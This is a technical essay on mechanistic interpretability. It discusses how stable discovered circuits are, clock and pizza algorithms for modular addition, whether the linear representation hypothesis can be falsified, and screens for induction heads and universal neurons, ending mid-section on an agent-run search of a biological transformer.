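The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. With nine possible statements, the maximum was about 89%. The most common statement, that the circuit was distributed and in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The next most common, that it was sparse and in the late layers, came from 28.5%. No single choice explained the disagreement. Fixing the measure of faithfulness reduced it most, but 59.4% of pairs still differed.

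Circuit size explains much of the remaining disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%.

Size also affects the study's median overlap, with the median pair of circuits sharing only 4% of their connections. A circuit with 10 connections can't have an overlap above 0.1% with a circuit of 10,000, even if the larger one contains all of the smaller. Based on the published counts of circuits at each size, about 47% of all pairs differed too much in size to overlap by more than 4%. We can therefore infer little from the median about how much two circuits of similar size would share.

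The circuits were still more consistent than random ones. At equal sizes, the full statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. Without matching for size, the random circuits looked more stable, but only because a large random circuit touches every component in the model and so always yields the same statement. Mahale concludes that the circuits carry real information but are too unstable to file as evidence.

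This preprint has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale has planned a replication on a second model but not yet run it. The sample is also lopsided. Nearly every circuit passed one of the four measures of faithfulness, so 52% of the circuits that remained came from that measure. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size were right on about 51% of examples. If being right means preferring "Mary" to "John", this is no better than guessing. Each setting may be defensible on its own, but an analyst who checked the result would probably not report such a circuit.

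### Different connections, same computation

The circuits might look different but still work in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a copying task. The model sees a series of unrelated words, and later the first few words again, and has to supply the word that followed them the first time. Induction heads perform this sort of task.

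They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, added a control condition with a natural mixture, and drew three separate samples for each. They then ran the same search method on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, the connections in circuits for different word-frequency bands overlapped by 0.37 on average. Two circuits for the same band, found from different samples, overlapped by only 0.39, so most of the difference between bands would have appeared even without a change of band. A researcher who ran the search only once per band could easily have missed this and concluded that the model has separate circuits for rare and common words.

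To test whether the remaining differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared, added those found for only one band, and measured accuracy on that band and on the others. Connections specialised for rare words should help with rare words much more than with common ones. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the connections' own band. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by at most 3 points.

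Two further results support the same conclusion. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy. And when the researchers swapped the residual stream at the last position between a sentence of rare words and one of common words, the model nearly always gave the answer that matched the sentence the activations came from. They made these swaps in the full models, so the second result shows that the models treat the bands alike, but not that any two circuits are interchangeable.

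To check that the method could find a difference if one existed, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token indicated whether to copy from the text or answer from a memorized table. In six of the models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect mechanisms that are this distinct.

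The circuits were still not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common words, but those found with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, since the search kept more connections for rare words. They studied only one family of models. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement again found that circuits with different connections transferred well between frequency bands, but it did not find that circuits for rare words were larger.

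### Two measures of sameness

Mahale treats this work as the strongest objection to the grid study, and answers it with a different measurement. If two circuits do the same thing, they should be right and wrong on the same examples. Mahale's circuits gave the same verdict on 60% of examples. Some agreement is inevitable, because two circuits that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of examples even if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

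κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Mahale measured a kappa of 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. Knowing which examples one circuit gets wrong is therefore almost no help in predicting which ones another gets wrong. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

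Bayat Makou and colleagues reported kappa as well, and their values were also low:

| | Mahale | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Search settings and prompts | Word frequency and the sample of sentences |
| Model and task | GPT-2 small, IOI | Five Pythia models, copying |
| Overlap in connections | Median 4% | Averages of 37% to 80%, depending on the model |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 51% to 95%, depending on size | At least 80% of the full model's, except in the smallest model |
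| Same verdict on an example | 60% | 78% to 93%, except in the smallest model |
| Kappa | 0.015 | Near 0 within a band, 0.15 to 0.27 between bands |

The disagreement is therefore more about what it means for two circuits to do the same thing than about the data. Bayat Makou and colleagues test whether one circuit's connections also help on another condition, and measure the result's average accuracy. Mahale tests whether two circuits succeed and fail on the same individual examples, which is stricter. Two circuits that both find the earlier copy of a word and retrieve the word after it could pass the first test but fail Mahale's, if each is missing different supporting connections and they therefore fail on different examples.

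The circuits also differed in quality. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method and one threshold per model, and nearly all their circuits performed the task well. Mahale deliberately varied the method, including the type of ablation. Ablation determines what the rest of the network passes to the circuit, so some of the errors may come from the replaced activations rather than the circuit itself.

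Differences in sampling may also have lowered both sets of kappa values. Mahale's random seed changes which prompts are sampled, and the paper does not state whether each pair of circuits was scored on the same prompts. If many pairs weren't, kappa would be close to 0 whatever the circuits computed. In the Pythia study, two circuits for the same band always come from different samples, which may be why their kappa is lower than that of circuits for different bands.

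The Pythia study gives fairly good evidence that one computation can produce many circuits. Mahale's kappa is weaker evidence that the computations differ, because the smallest circuits performed poorly. A better comparison would take circuits of similar size and accuracy from Mahale's grid and test whether the connections unique to one improve the others.

### The clock and the pizza

In other cases, networks with the same behaviour really do perform different computations. The best-known example is modular addition, which wraps around as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59.

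Most of these networks learn to place the numbers around a circle. The number a becomes the point E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/59. Earlier research by Neel Nanda and colleagues had shown how a network can add two numbers from there, by a method that Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The network adds the two angles with the identity

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

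and a matching one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum. This requires the network to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, and attention provides a way to do that.

Zhong and colleagues found that a network whose attention weights were fixed at a constant value used another method, which they call the pizza. It begins by averaging the two points:

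(E(a) + E(b)) / 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which "slice" of the circle contains the midpoint. The factor in front may be negative, which moves the midpoint to the opposite slice, so the slices come in pairs and the network needs something like an absolute value. Ordinary neurons compute this easily. The resulting score for c is

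|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the two inputs. When a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the scores are close to zero. The network makes up for this by using several circles with different values of w, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on another. The pizza network was right on 32.8% of inputs with one circle and 91.4% with three.

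Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the methods apart. When they isolated a single circle in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. They also measured how strongly the correct answer's score depends on a − b, using a quantity that is near 0 for strong dependence and near 1 for none. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for an ordinary transformer, which used the clock. Small changes in a network's width or attention strength could switch it between the two methods, and some networks used neither.

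Both methods give the correct sum but different scores, so whether these networks "behave the same" depends on whether we compare only their answers or also their scores.

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders after division by several suitable divisors. The neurons form clusters, one for each value of w, and each cluster favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers. In one pizza network, for example, a neuron that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. Only the right answer fits every cluster. The paper compares a pizza network with a clock network and finds this pattern in both, though it acknowledges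 that the two networks differ at a lower level.

### Which description stays the same

For the copying task, the general description is more stable than the list of connections. "This model copies with induction heads" would have been true whichever circuit the search returned. In the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head were among the components shared by every condition. The connections that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for only one band came disproportionately from heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

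A list of components falls between the two. The connections common to all five conditions performed badly on their own in the largest model. When the researchers also restored every other outgoing connection from the same components, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points. They warn that evaluating whole components makes an incomplete list of connections look faithful. The result also means that a claim about which heads take part can hold even when a claim about how they are connected fails, though this is partly because the first claim is weaker.

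For modular addition, the general description "this network adds numbers by placing them on circles" is true of both the clock and the pizza, and it holds across many training runs. But it leaves out the fact that one network struggles with certain pairs of inputs on each circle while the other does not. Someone who wants to predict errors or edit the network needs to know which method it uses. The description in terms of remainders is more informative than "circles", but it also leaves out the difference between the clock and the pizza.

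Broad claims can also be unstable. Mahale's statements were very broad, mostly conveying whether a circuit lies in the early, middle or late layers, yet at equal circuit sizes they still conflicted in more than a quarter of pairs. They contained nothing about how the circuit works. The description of induction heads, by contrast, specifies the steps and leaves the location open.

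## Can a claim about a kind of mechanism be shown to be false?

The description of induction heads doesn't specify their location, so it is harder to refute than a claim about one head. If head 5.5 of GPT-2 small failed the test on repeated random tokens, that would be strong evidence that it isn't an induction head. The claim that the model contains induction heads could still be true, because any of the other 143 heads might be one.

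### "There is" and "all"

The philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientific claims must be open to refutation, pointed out that existential and universal claims differ in whether evidence can prove or refute them. The existential claim "There is a mechanism of kind K" is proved by one instance, but failing to find one in a particular place doesn't refute it, because the instance may be somewhere else. A single genuine counterexample refutes the universal claim "All features are of kind K", which can't be proved by any number of examples.

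Hypotheses about mechanisms often combine universal and existential claims. "Every transformer with at least two attention layers contains an induction head" is universal about networks and existential about the heads inside each one. A single network without an induction head would refute it, but we would have to check every head in a network to show that it has none. The claim that models with a single attention layer have no induction heads is easier to test, because finding one such head in one of these models would refute it.

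An existential claim, which says that at least one mechanism of a given kind exists, can be refuted if researchers can complete the search for it. In GPT-2 small, they can test every attention head. They also need a signature (a measurable property that marks members of the class), a threshold for counting a head as a member, and an estimate of how often the test misses a real member.

### What a negative search is worth

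Suppose we assign a prior probability of 0.5 to the claim that GPT-2 small contains a head of kind K. If the claim is true, exactly one of the model's 144 heads is of kind K, and each head is equally likely to be that one. Our test detects a head of kind K with probability 0.8 and never gives a false positive.

We test one named head, and the result is negative. If the class claim is false, this result was certain. If it is true, the probability of a negative result was 1 − 0.8/144, or about 0.9944, because the test is positive only if this head is the instance and the test detects it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the class claim is now

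(0.5 × 0.9944) / (0.5 × 0.9944 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.499

The probability of the class claim has barely changed, but the probability of the specific claim that this head is the instance has fallen by about four fifths, from 0.0035 to 0.0007.

Now suppose we test all 144 heads and every result is negative. If the class claim is true, this can happen only if the test missed the one real instance, which has a probability of 0.2. The probability of the class claim becomes

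(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

This isn't a refutation in the strict logical sense, but it would be a good reason to stop relying on the claim.

The result depends heavily on the chance of detection, d. A complete negative search lowers the probability from 0.5 to (1 − d)/(2 − d), which is about 0.05 when d is 0.95 but 0.47 when d is 0.1. Even a search through every head therefore provides very little evidence if the test is poor, and we can't say how much it provides without knowing d. Repeating the test helps only if its misses are random, because it will always miss a head that does the job in a way the signature doesn't capture.

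A hypothesis is also easier to refute if it predicts many instances. If the claim implied two instances, and the test's chances of missing each one were independent, a complete search that found neither would reduce the probability to about 0.04.

If a search finds nothing, someone can still defend the class claim by lowering the threshold, changing the signature, or suggesting that several heads perform the function together. Any of these revisions might be correct, but each changes the claim, so the negative result is no longer a direct test of it.

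### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is much broader and concerns how networks represent features in general. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes it as the hypothesis that networks encode information as a sum of feature vectors. Each feature has its own vector, weighted by how strongly the feature is present.

The superposition hypothesis adds that a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes an activation vector x with n numbers as

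x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Each f is a feature's vector and each a is its strength. There are more features (m) than dimensions (n), but most strengths are zero on any given input. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. If few features are active at once, the small overlaps between them cause little interference.

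These hypotheses predict that a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, can detect a feature, and that adding the feature's vector to the activations makes the network behave as if the feature were present. Superposition would also explain why single neurons respond to several unrelated things. It suggests separating the features with a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If the hypotheses are right, many of the dictionary's directions should be interpretable.

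Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considers this sequence of theory, prediction and success "genuinely quite great science". How much of the success a random baseline would match is a separate question. But *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) also distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis from a strong one. The weak form is that networks represent many features as directions, and Smith thinks the evidence supports it well. The strong form is that networks represent everything as directions, so their whole computation consists of manipulating them. He points out that finding many linear representations is not necessarily strong evidence for the strong form, which is a universal claim and so has to be tested by looking for exceptions.

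A claim about a kind of mechanism also needs a stable meaning before it can be shown to be false. Victor Veitch began the research behind his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* by trying to decide whether the linear representation hypothesis was true. He soon switched to working out what it meant, and found at least three senses of "linear representation" in the literature.

### Circles for days and months

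Engels, Michaud and colleagues carried out the best-known search for exceptions to the linear representation hypothesis in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They split the hypothesis into two claims and challenged only the first, that every representation in a large language model lies along a one-dimensional line. The second is that the model's state is a simple, sparse sum of these representations.

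Any two one-dimensional features that occur together produce a two-dimensional pattern, so such a pattern alone is not a counterexample. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for irreducible features. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds of the second. A circle doesn't split in either way. Each horizontal position on a circle allows only two vertical positions, so the coordinates are far from independent, and both are usually nonzero.

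Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so they used two measures of degree. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where a and b are the two parts, I is their mutual information (how much one tells us about the other), and the minimum is over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of the feature's active points that fit inside a narrow straight band. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

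Engels and colleagues looked for candidates using sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Training penalises a sparse autoencoder for every direction it uses, which discourages building a circle out of two perpendicular directions. The autoencoder will probably learn many directions around the circle instead, with neighbouring ones pointing roughly the same way. The researchers grouped directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

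In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century were arranged in order around circles, and in Mistral the days and months were too. The GPT-2 circles were picked out by eye, but the two measures agreed fairly well with that selection. Out of 1,000 groups, the days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the task. In Llama and Mistral, the researchers moved the point on the circle from one day or month to another, and replaced everything else in that activation with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed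 the answer almost as much as patching in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day or month. This is good evidence that the models read the day or month from the circle on these questions.

The search found few other interpretable examples. Engels and colleagues suggest this could be because few exist, most have more than two dimensions, the clustering is too weak to find them, or people failed to interpret some of the high-scoring groups.

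### Refutation or revision

If the circles are irreducible, they refute the claim that every representation lies along a line, but not the claim that activations are sums of features. As Engels and colleagues acknowledge, we can always describe a circle as two one-dimensional features, its horizontal and vertical coordinates, and add them to the other features. They propose instead that activations are sparse sums of low-dimensional, irreducible features. They describe this as a stricter version of the original superposition hypothesis because it adds a requirement about which pieces count as separate features. The circles count against the further claim that all these separate features are one-dimensional.

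Chris Olah responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that an earlier definition from his team had conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they are mathematically linear. He kept the second, which requires features to combine by addition and to become more intense as their vectors get longer. He thought most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, but a failure of mathematical linearity would send researchers "back to the drawing board". Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense.

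The evidence seems to have refuted one part of the hypothesis, and researchers kept the other part, which the evidence did not address. The remaining part could still be wrong. It implies that moving outwards along a ray changes only a feature's intensity, so a feature whose meaning changed with distance would be a counterexample. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Csordás and colleagues that recurrent neural networks can store sequences in non-linear representations. This finding would count against a version of the hypothesis that covers all neural networks, but not against one restricted to large language models.

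Olah also suggested a way to tell whether a circle is one continuous feature or a set of separate ones. He wrote that if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a continuous feature.

### The weekday circle since 2024

Engels and colleagues ran a test much like this. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrase moved towards Sunday on the circle and the late one towards Tuesday, as we would expect if the circle represented continuous time.

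Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, added controls and reached a different conclusion. They also found that times of day shifted the representation in the expected direction, but clock times moved it by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts.

They also tested whether the model uses these shifts. Given a prompt like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Llama 3.1 8B must predict an hour. Moving the activation for "Wednesday" halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it equally far along a direction that separates "late" from "early", outside the circle's plane, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day, but not as a position between two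 weekdays.

Another possibility was that the gaps represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentences became less certain, the activations mostly moved along one day's spoke towards the centre rather than around the circle towards the other day. In natural text, too, the representations formed seven clusters once the researchers subtracted the effect each context had on all seven days.

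Finally, they moved the activation around the circle in equal steps near the start of the network. In later layers, there was little change near each weekday and rapid change between weekdays. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. They don't regard the circle as spurious, and they note that weekdays, being discrete, may be especially likely to give this result. They left continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

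Engels and colleagues had noted that continuity would lower the mixture index further, and so strengthen the case for one irreducible feature. The new results weaken that support for the original counterexample, but they don't restore the old hypothesis. If each weekday has its own one-dimensional feature, neighbouring features are only about 51 degrees apart in the plane of the circle, whereas the superposition hypothesis requires separate features to be nearly perpendicular.

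Other researchers have looked for multi-dimensional features elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues list reports of helices for numbers and structured representations of place, time and colour. They also cite reasons for caution. Prieto and colleagues found in 2026 that circular arrangements can arise from correlations in the training data, and Feucht and colleagues found that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using that circle in its calculations.

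*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders fail to recover concepts whose geometry breaks their built-in assumptions, for instance when some concepts have more dimensions than others. A new design that accounted for this uncovered previously hidden concepts. The chance of detection, discussed in the example with 144 heads, may therefore be low for the features that would count against the hypothesis. This makes the small number of circles that Engels and colleagues found weak evidence that such features are rare.

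### The charge of redefinition

A sceptic could argue from the same history that the hypothesis survives because researchers change its terms. In the comments on his post, Smith says that researchers often left the feature hypothesis fairly vague, which makes it hard to disprove. He adds that a looser definition of "feature" could rescue it, and calls this "a common move".

If "feature" means whatever a network represents with a direction, then "all features are directions" is true by definition and predicts nothing. The revised hypothesis has a milder version of this problem because it allows any "low-dimensional" feature without limiting how many dimensions count as low. Every extra dimension allows more patterns and makes the claim harder to refute. Features that people can't understand also make refutation harder. One commenter on Smith's post argued that existing techniques can't distinguish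 a false strong hypothesis from a true one with such features.

One remedy is to define representation without mentioning geometry. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about that property, if the network uses that information for its task, and if an intervention on the pattern can make the network treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. None of these criteria requires a direction, so a property that met all three but that no linear probe could detect would be a counterexample to the claim that all features are directions. Checking for such a direction would be manageable even though there are infinitely many, because training a linear probe looks for the best one among all of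 them.

Smith proposes a different sort of counterexample, a structure that clearly does something in the network's algorithm but doesn't break down into directions. For example, a chess-playing network might store the rule for how a knight moves as an explicit feature, or it might follow the rule only through the combined effect of many circuits and heuristics. In the second case, no search would find a direction for the rule. He also notes that the stronger versions of the hypothesis seem to predict a fixed set of true features that a large enough sparse autoencoder should settle on. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

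### Lakatos's reply

The philosopher Imre Lakatos defended changing a theory after a failed prediction, as long as the change leads to progress. He thought we should judge a series of related theories, which he called a research programme, rather than each theory on its own. A programme has a hard core of basic assumptions and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change the belt. The core may be testable in principle, but *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* (2012) explains that its supporters decide not to let failed tests count against it.

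A standard example, which *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) also uses, is the orbit of Uranus. When the planet did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed that an unknown planet was disturbing it. This protected the theory, but it also gave them a place to look, and they found Neptune. They later tried the same approach with Mercury but never found the planet they had proposed.

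Lakatos therefore required each change to add content, as *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) points out. A progressive programme makes new predictions, some of which succeed, while a degenerating one only accommodates results after the fact. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), which uses this standard to defend neural networks as models of the brain, adds that researchers in a degenerating programme tend to keep confirming very similar ideas. This warning is useful for interpretability, where one more example of a feature with its own direction adds little support to a hypothesis that already has thousands.

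By this standard, allowing multi-dimensional features was a progressive change. It suggested that similar directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary would sometimes belong to a single larger shape, and that models would compute with that shape. Both predictions had some success. Researchers had already found circles in small networks trained on modular addition, so the result wasn't a complete surprise, but nobody had shown a language model using one to represent a concept.

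The prediction about continuity has done worse, and that failure still matters despite Lakatos's reply. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) stresses that he never abandoned falsification, because failed predictions help distinguish a degenerating programme from a progressive one. If researchers now said that by "feature manifold" they had only ever meant seven separate clusters, they would be giving up the part of the idea that made it testable.

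Researchers can also give up a broad hypothesis without a decisive experiment. Looking back at his post, Smith wrote that the strong feature hypothesis had once been extremely widespread in interpretability but had become much less so. He thought he should have said outright that it was wrong. His main reason was conceptual. Even if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature comes to stand for the concept. Smith is assessing his own prediction, so his account of the field calls for some caution.

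The main weakness of Lakatos's standard is that it doesn't specify how many failed searches are enough to justify abandoning a programme, though it can help us compare how two programmes have done so far. According to *String Theory and General Methodology* (2009), he advised scientists not to give up too quickly, because even a very progressive programme can go through a bad period.

### Falsifiable explanations

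Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability requires explanations to be falsifiable. Explanations must also be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, and trace the causal steps that produce the behaviour.

The definition is compatible with Lakatos's view that scientists may protect a core from refutation. It applies to explanations of what a particular network does on particular data, and "GPT-2 small contains induction heads" does not yet explain any behaviour. That claim becomes part of an explanation when someone says which heads are involved and what they contribute. A researcher could therefore accept the condition for finished explanations and still use a broader hypothesis to decide where to look.

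Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves rely on a broad claim like this, their Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability would be intractable without it. The principle implies that each of these networks has an understandable description, but nobody can search every possible description. Years of failing to find one would make the principle less plausible but could not refute it, so it seems to work much like one of Lakatos's hard cores.

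They also warn that every method depends on some theory. Sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that features are sparse and linear. They return a list of directions whatever the network contains, so the list alone can't test whether the network represents features as directions. Engels and colleagues ran a more informative test because they examined the shapes that groups of directions formed, and those shapes could have turned out to be reducible.

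## How does a broad hypothesis become a search through a whole network?

To find out whether GPT-2 small contains a head of kind K, a researcher needs a test that works on all 144 heads. A screen applies one such test to every unit in a large set and keeps the units that pass. The researcher chooses the units (heads, neurons or learned features) and a signature to test for, scores every unit, and then examines the high scorers by other means, usually by intervening on them.

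The five searches below differ in how much the hypothesis specified before the search began. They run roughly from a search for induction heads, whose algorithm researchers already knew, to one based on a theory about the brain rather than language models.

### Induction heads in 34 models

Elhage and colleagues had identified induction heads partly from their weights, which are much harder to analyse in large models with MLP layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behaviour instead. The test input is a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. On this input, an induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

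Both properties are easy to measure. If a sequence of n tokens appears twice, a perfect prefix-matching head at position i in the second copy puts all its attention on position i − n + 1. Averaging this attention, A(i, i − n + 1), over the second copy gives a score between 0 and 1. Scores for real heads vary continuously, but a clear subset of heads scores far above chance.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and found that induction heads formed in models of every size except those with only one layer. Tom Lieberum applied the same definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found candidates mostly in the middle and later layers. The class therefore applies well beyond the models in which researchers first described it.

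The screen was part of Olsson and colleagues' case that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning here means that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than early ones, which they measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared during the same period of training.

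This coincidence in timing doesn't show that the heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that models might learn a general ability to combine layers at this stage, which would make induction heads and other useful mechanisms possible. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so changes that happened at different times could appear simultaneous.

They therefore changed the architecture. To give even one-layer models the information that a previous-token head normally supplies, Olsson and colleagues replaced the key kⱼ at each position j with a mixture:

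k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns a separate number s, between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. We would expect this if induction heads drive the improvement, but it shows only that they are sufficient for it, not that large models rely on nothing else.

The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads, and ablating most other heads increased the in-context learning score. The paper reports no ablations on its full-scale models, and it rates the evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning in those models as medium in strength and correlational.

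### How much of a head's behaviour induction explains

A head can pass both tests on random tokens and still mostly do something else in ordinary text. In the forum dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant claimed that induction heads don't exist, meaning that induction is not a good explanation of what any head does. The sceptical side suggested that induction might explain less than 1% of what is going on in these heads.

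Another participant proposed a concrete way to measure this. Replace the head with computer code that does strict induction, and see how much of the damage from ablating the head this undoes:

share explained = (L_ablated − L_code) / (L_ablated − L_full)

Each L is the model's loss, and L_ablated is the loss when the head's output is fixed at its average. If the loss is 3.00 for the full model, 3.10 with the head ablated and 3.085 with the code replacing the head, then the code recovers 15% of the increase in loss caused by ablation.

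On this measure, the sceptical side raised its guess to perhaps 10–20%, and another reply said this fitted their causal scrubbing results. These are rough figures from a conversation. Redwood Research's figure of 35% for the textbook hypothesis in a two-layer model is higher, but that test used text on which induction was likely to help.

The defenders of induction heads allowed that the heads might do other things, and they listed several variants of the behaviour, such as matching a longer run of tokens or choosing between B and C when both have followed A. They argued that some heads look strongly induction-like, others look irrelevant to the task, and the pattern recurs across models, even though a trained network could have been incomprehensible throughout.

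They also gave a better-explained example, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had listed as a negative name mover. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing described its general role as copy suppression, or lowering the score of a token that the model would otherwise copy from earlier in the text. Restricting the head to this behaviour recovered 77% of the loss on the full range of text. A more specific account of how the head does this recovered only 30–40%.

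The participants disagreed about how high the figure needs to be. One argued for about 99%, saying that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would leave a model about as good as GPT-3.5, and that everything that makes GPT-4 dangerous could be in the missing 2%. The reply was that the important differences between the two models are probably concentrated in a few places, and that some of the loss comes from the crude way ablation disturbs a network.

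This dispute is mostly about what researchers can claim about the heads a screen finds. Researchers can still use a signature that captures 10–20% of a head's effect to choose which heads to study, but it is a poor description of what those heads do.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for a class of neurons defined without reference to any algorithm. They reasoned that if training repeatedly produces the same neuron from different random starting points, the neuron is probably doing something useful and interpretable.

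"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" used correlated activations as the signature of a universal neuron. It ran five GPT-2 models that differed in their random seed on the same 100 million tokens, and compared the activations of every neuron with those of every neuron in the other models. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so each pair of models that size requires about 1.4 billion comparisons. A neuron counted as universal if it had close counterparts in the other models, judged against a null baseline. Between 1% and 5% of neurons passed.

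This search only identifies neurons worth examining. The researchers still had to work out what the universal neurons do. They found that most had clear interpretations and fell into a small number of families, such as neurons that respond to particular tokens, position, syntax or topic. They also identified recurring roles from the neurons' weights, such as switching off an attention head, making the model's prediction more or less certain, and raising or lowering the scores of a whole set of tokens.

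The pass rate may be low because most mechanisms differ between training runs, or because the runs share mechanisms that don't line up with single neurons. If features are directions spread across many neurons, two models could represent the same feature without a matching pair of neurons. The search compared only individual neurons, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

### A search by AI agents in a biological model

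A 2026 search of scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual human cells, specified even less about the mechanism. The mechanism class was any compact geometric structure, or manifold, that represents a biological process. For example, a cell's position on the manifold might correspond to how far it has developed. The search units were scGPT's 96 attention heads, eight in each of 12 layers.

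Two AI agents, one running analyses and the other reviewing them, searched under quality criteria the researcher had registered in advance. They varied the biological process (such as cell development or gene regulation), the quantity taken from the heads, and the method for fitting a shape. So the signature changed during the search, whereas Olsson and colleagues had fixed theirs. The most successful candidate was a structure of eight to ten dimensions, with blood stem cells at one end and mature blood cells on separate branches. The branching matched what biologists know about blood cell development.

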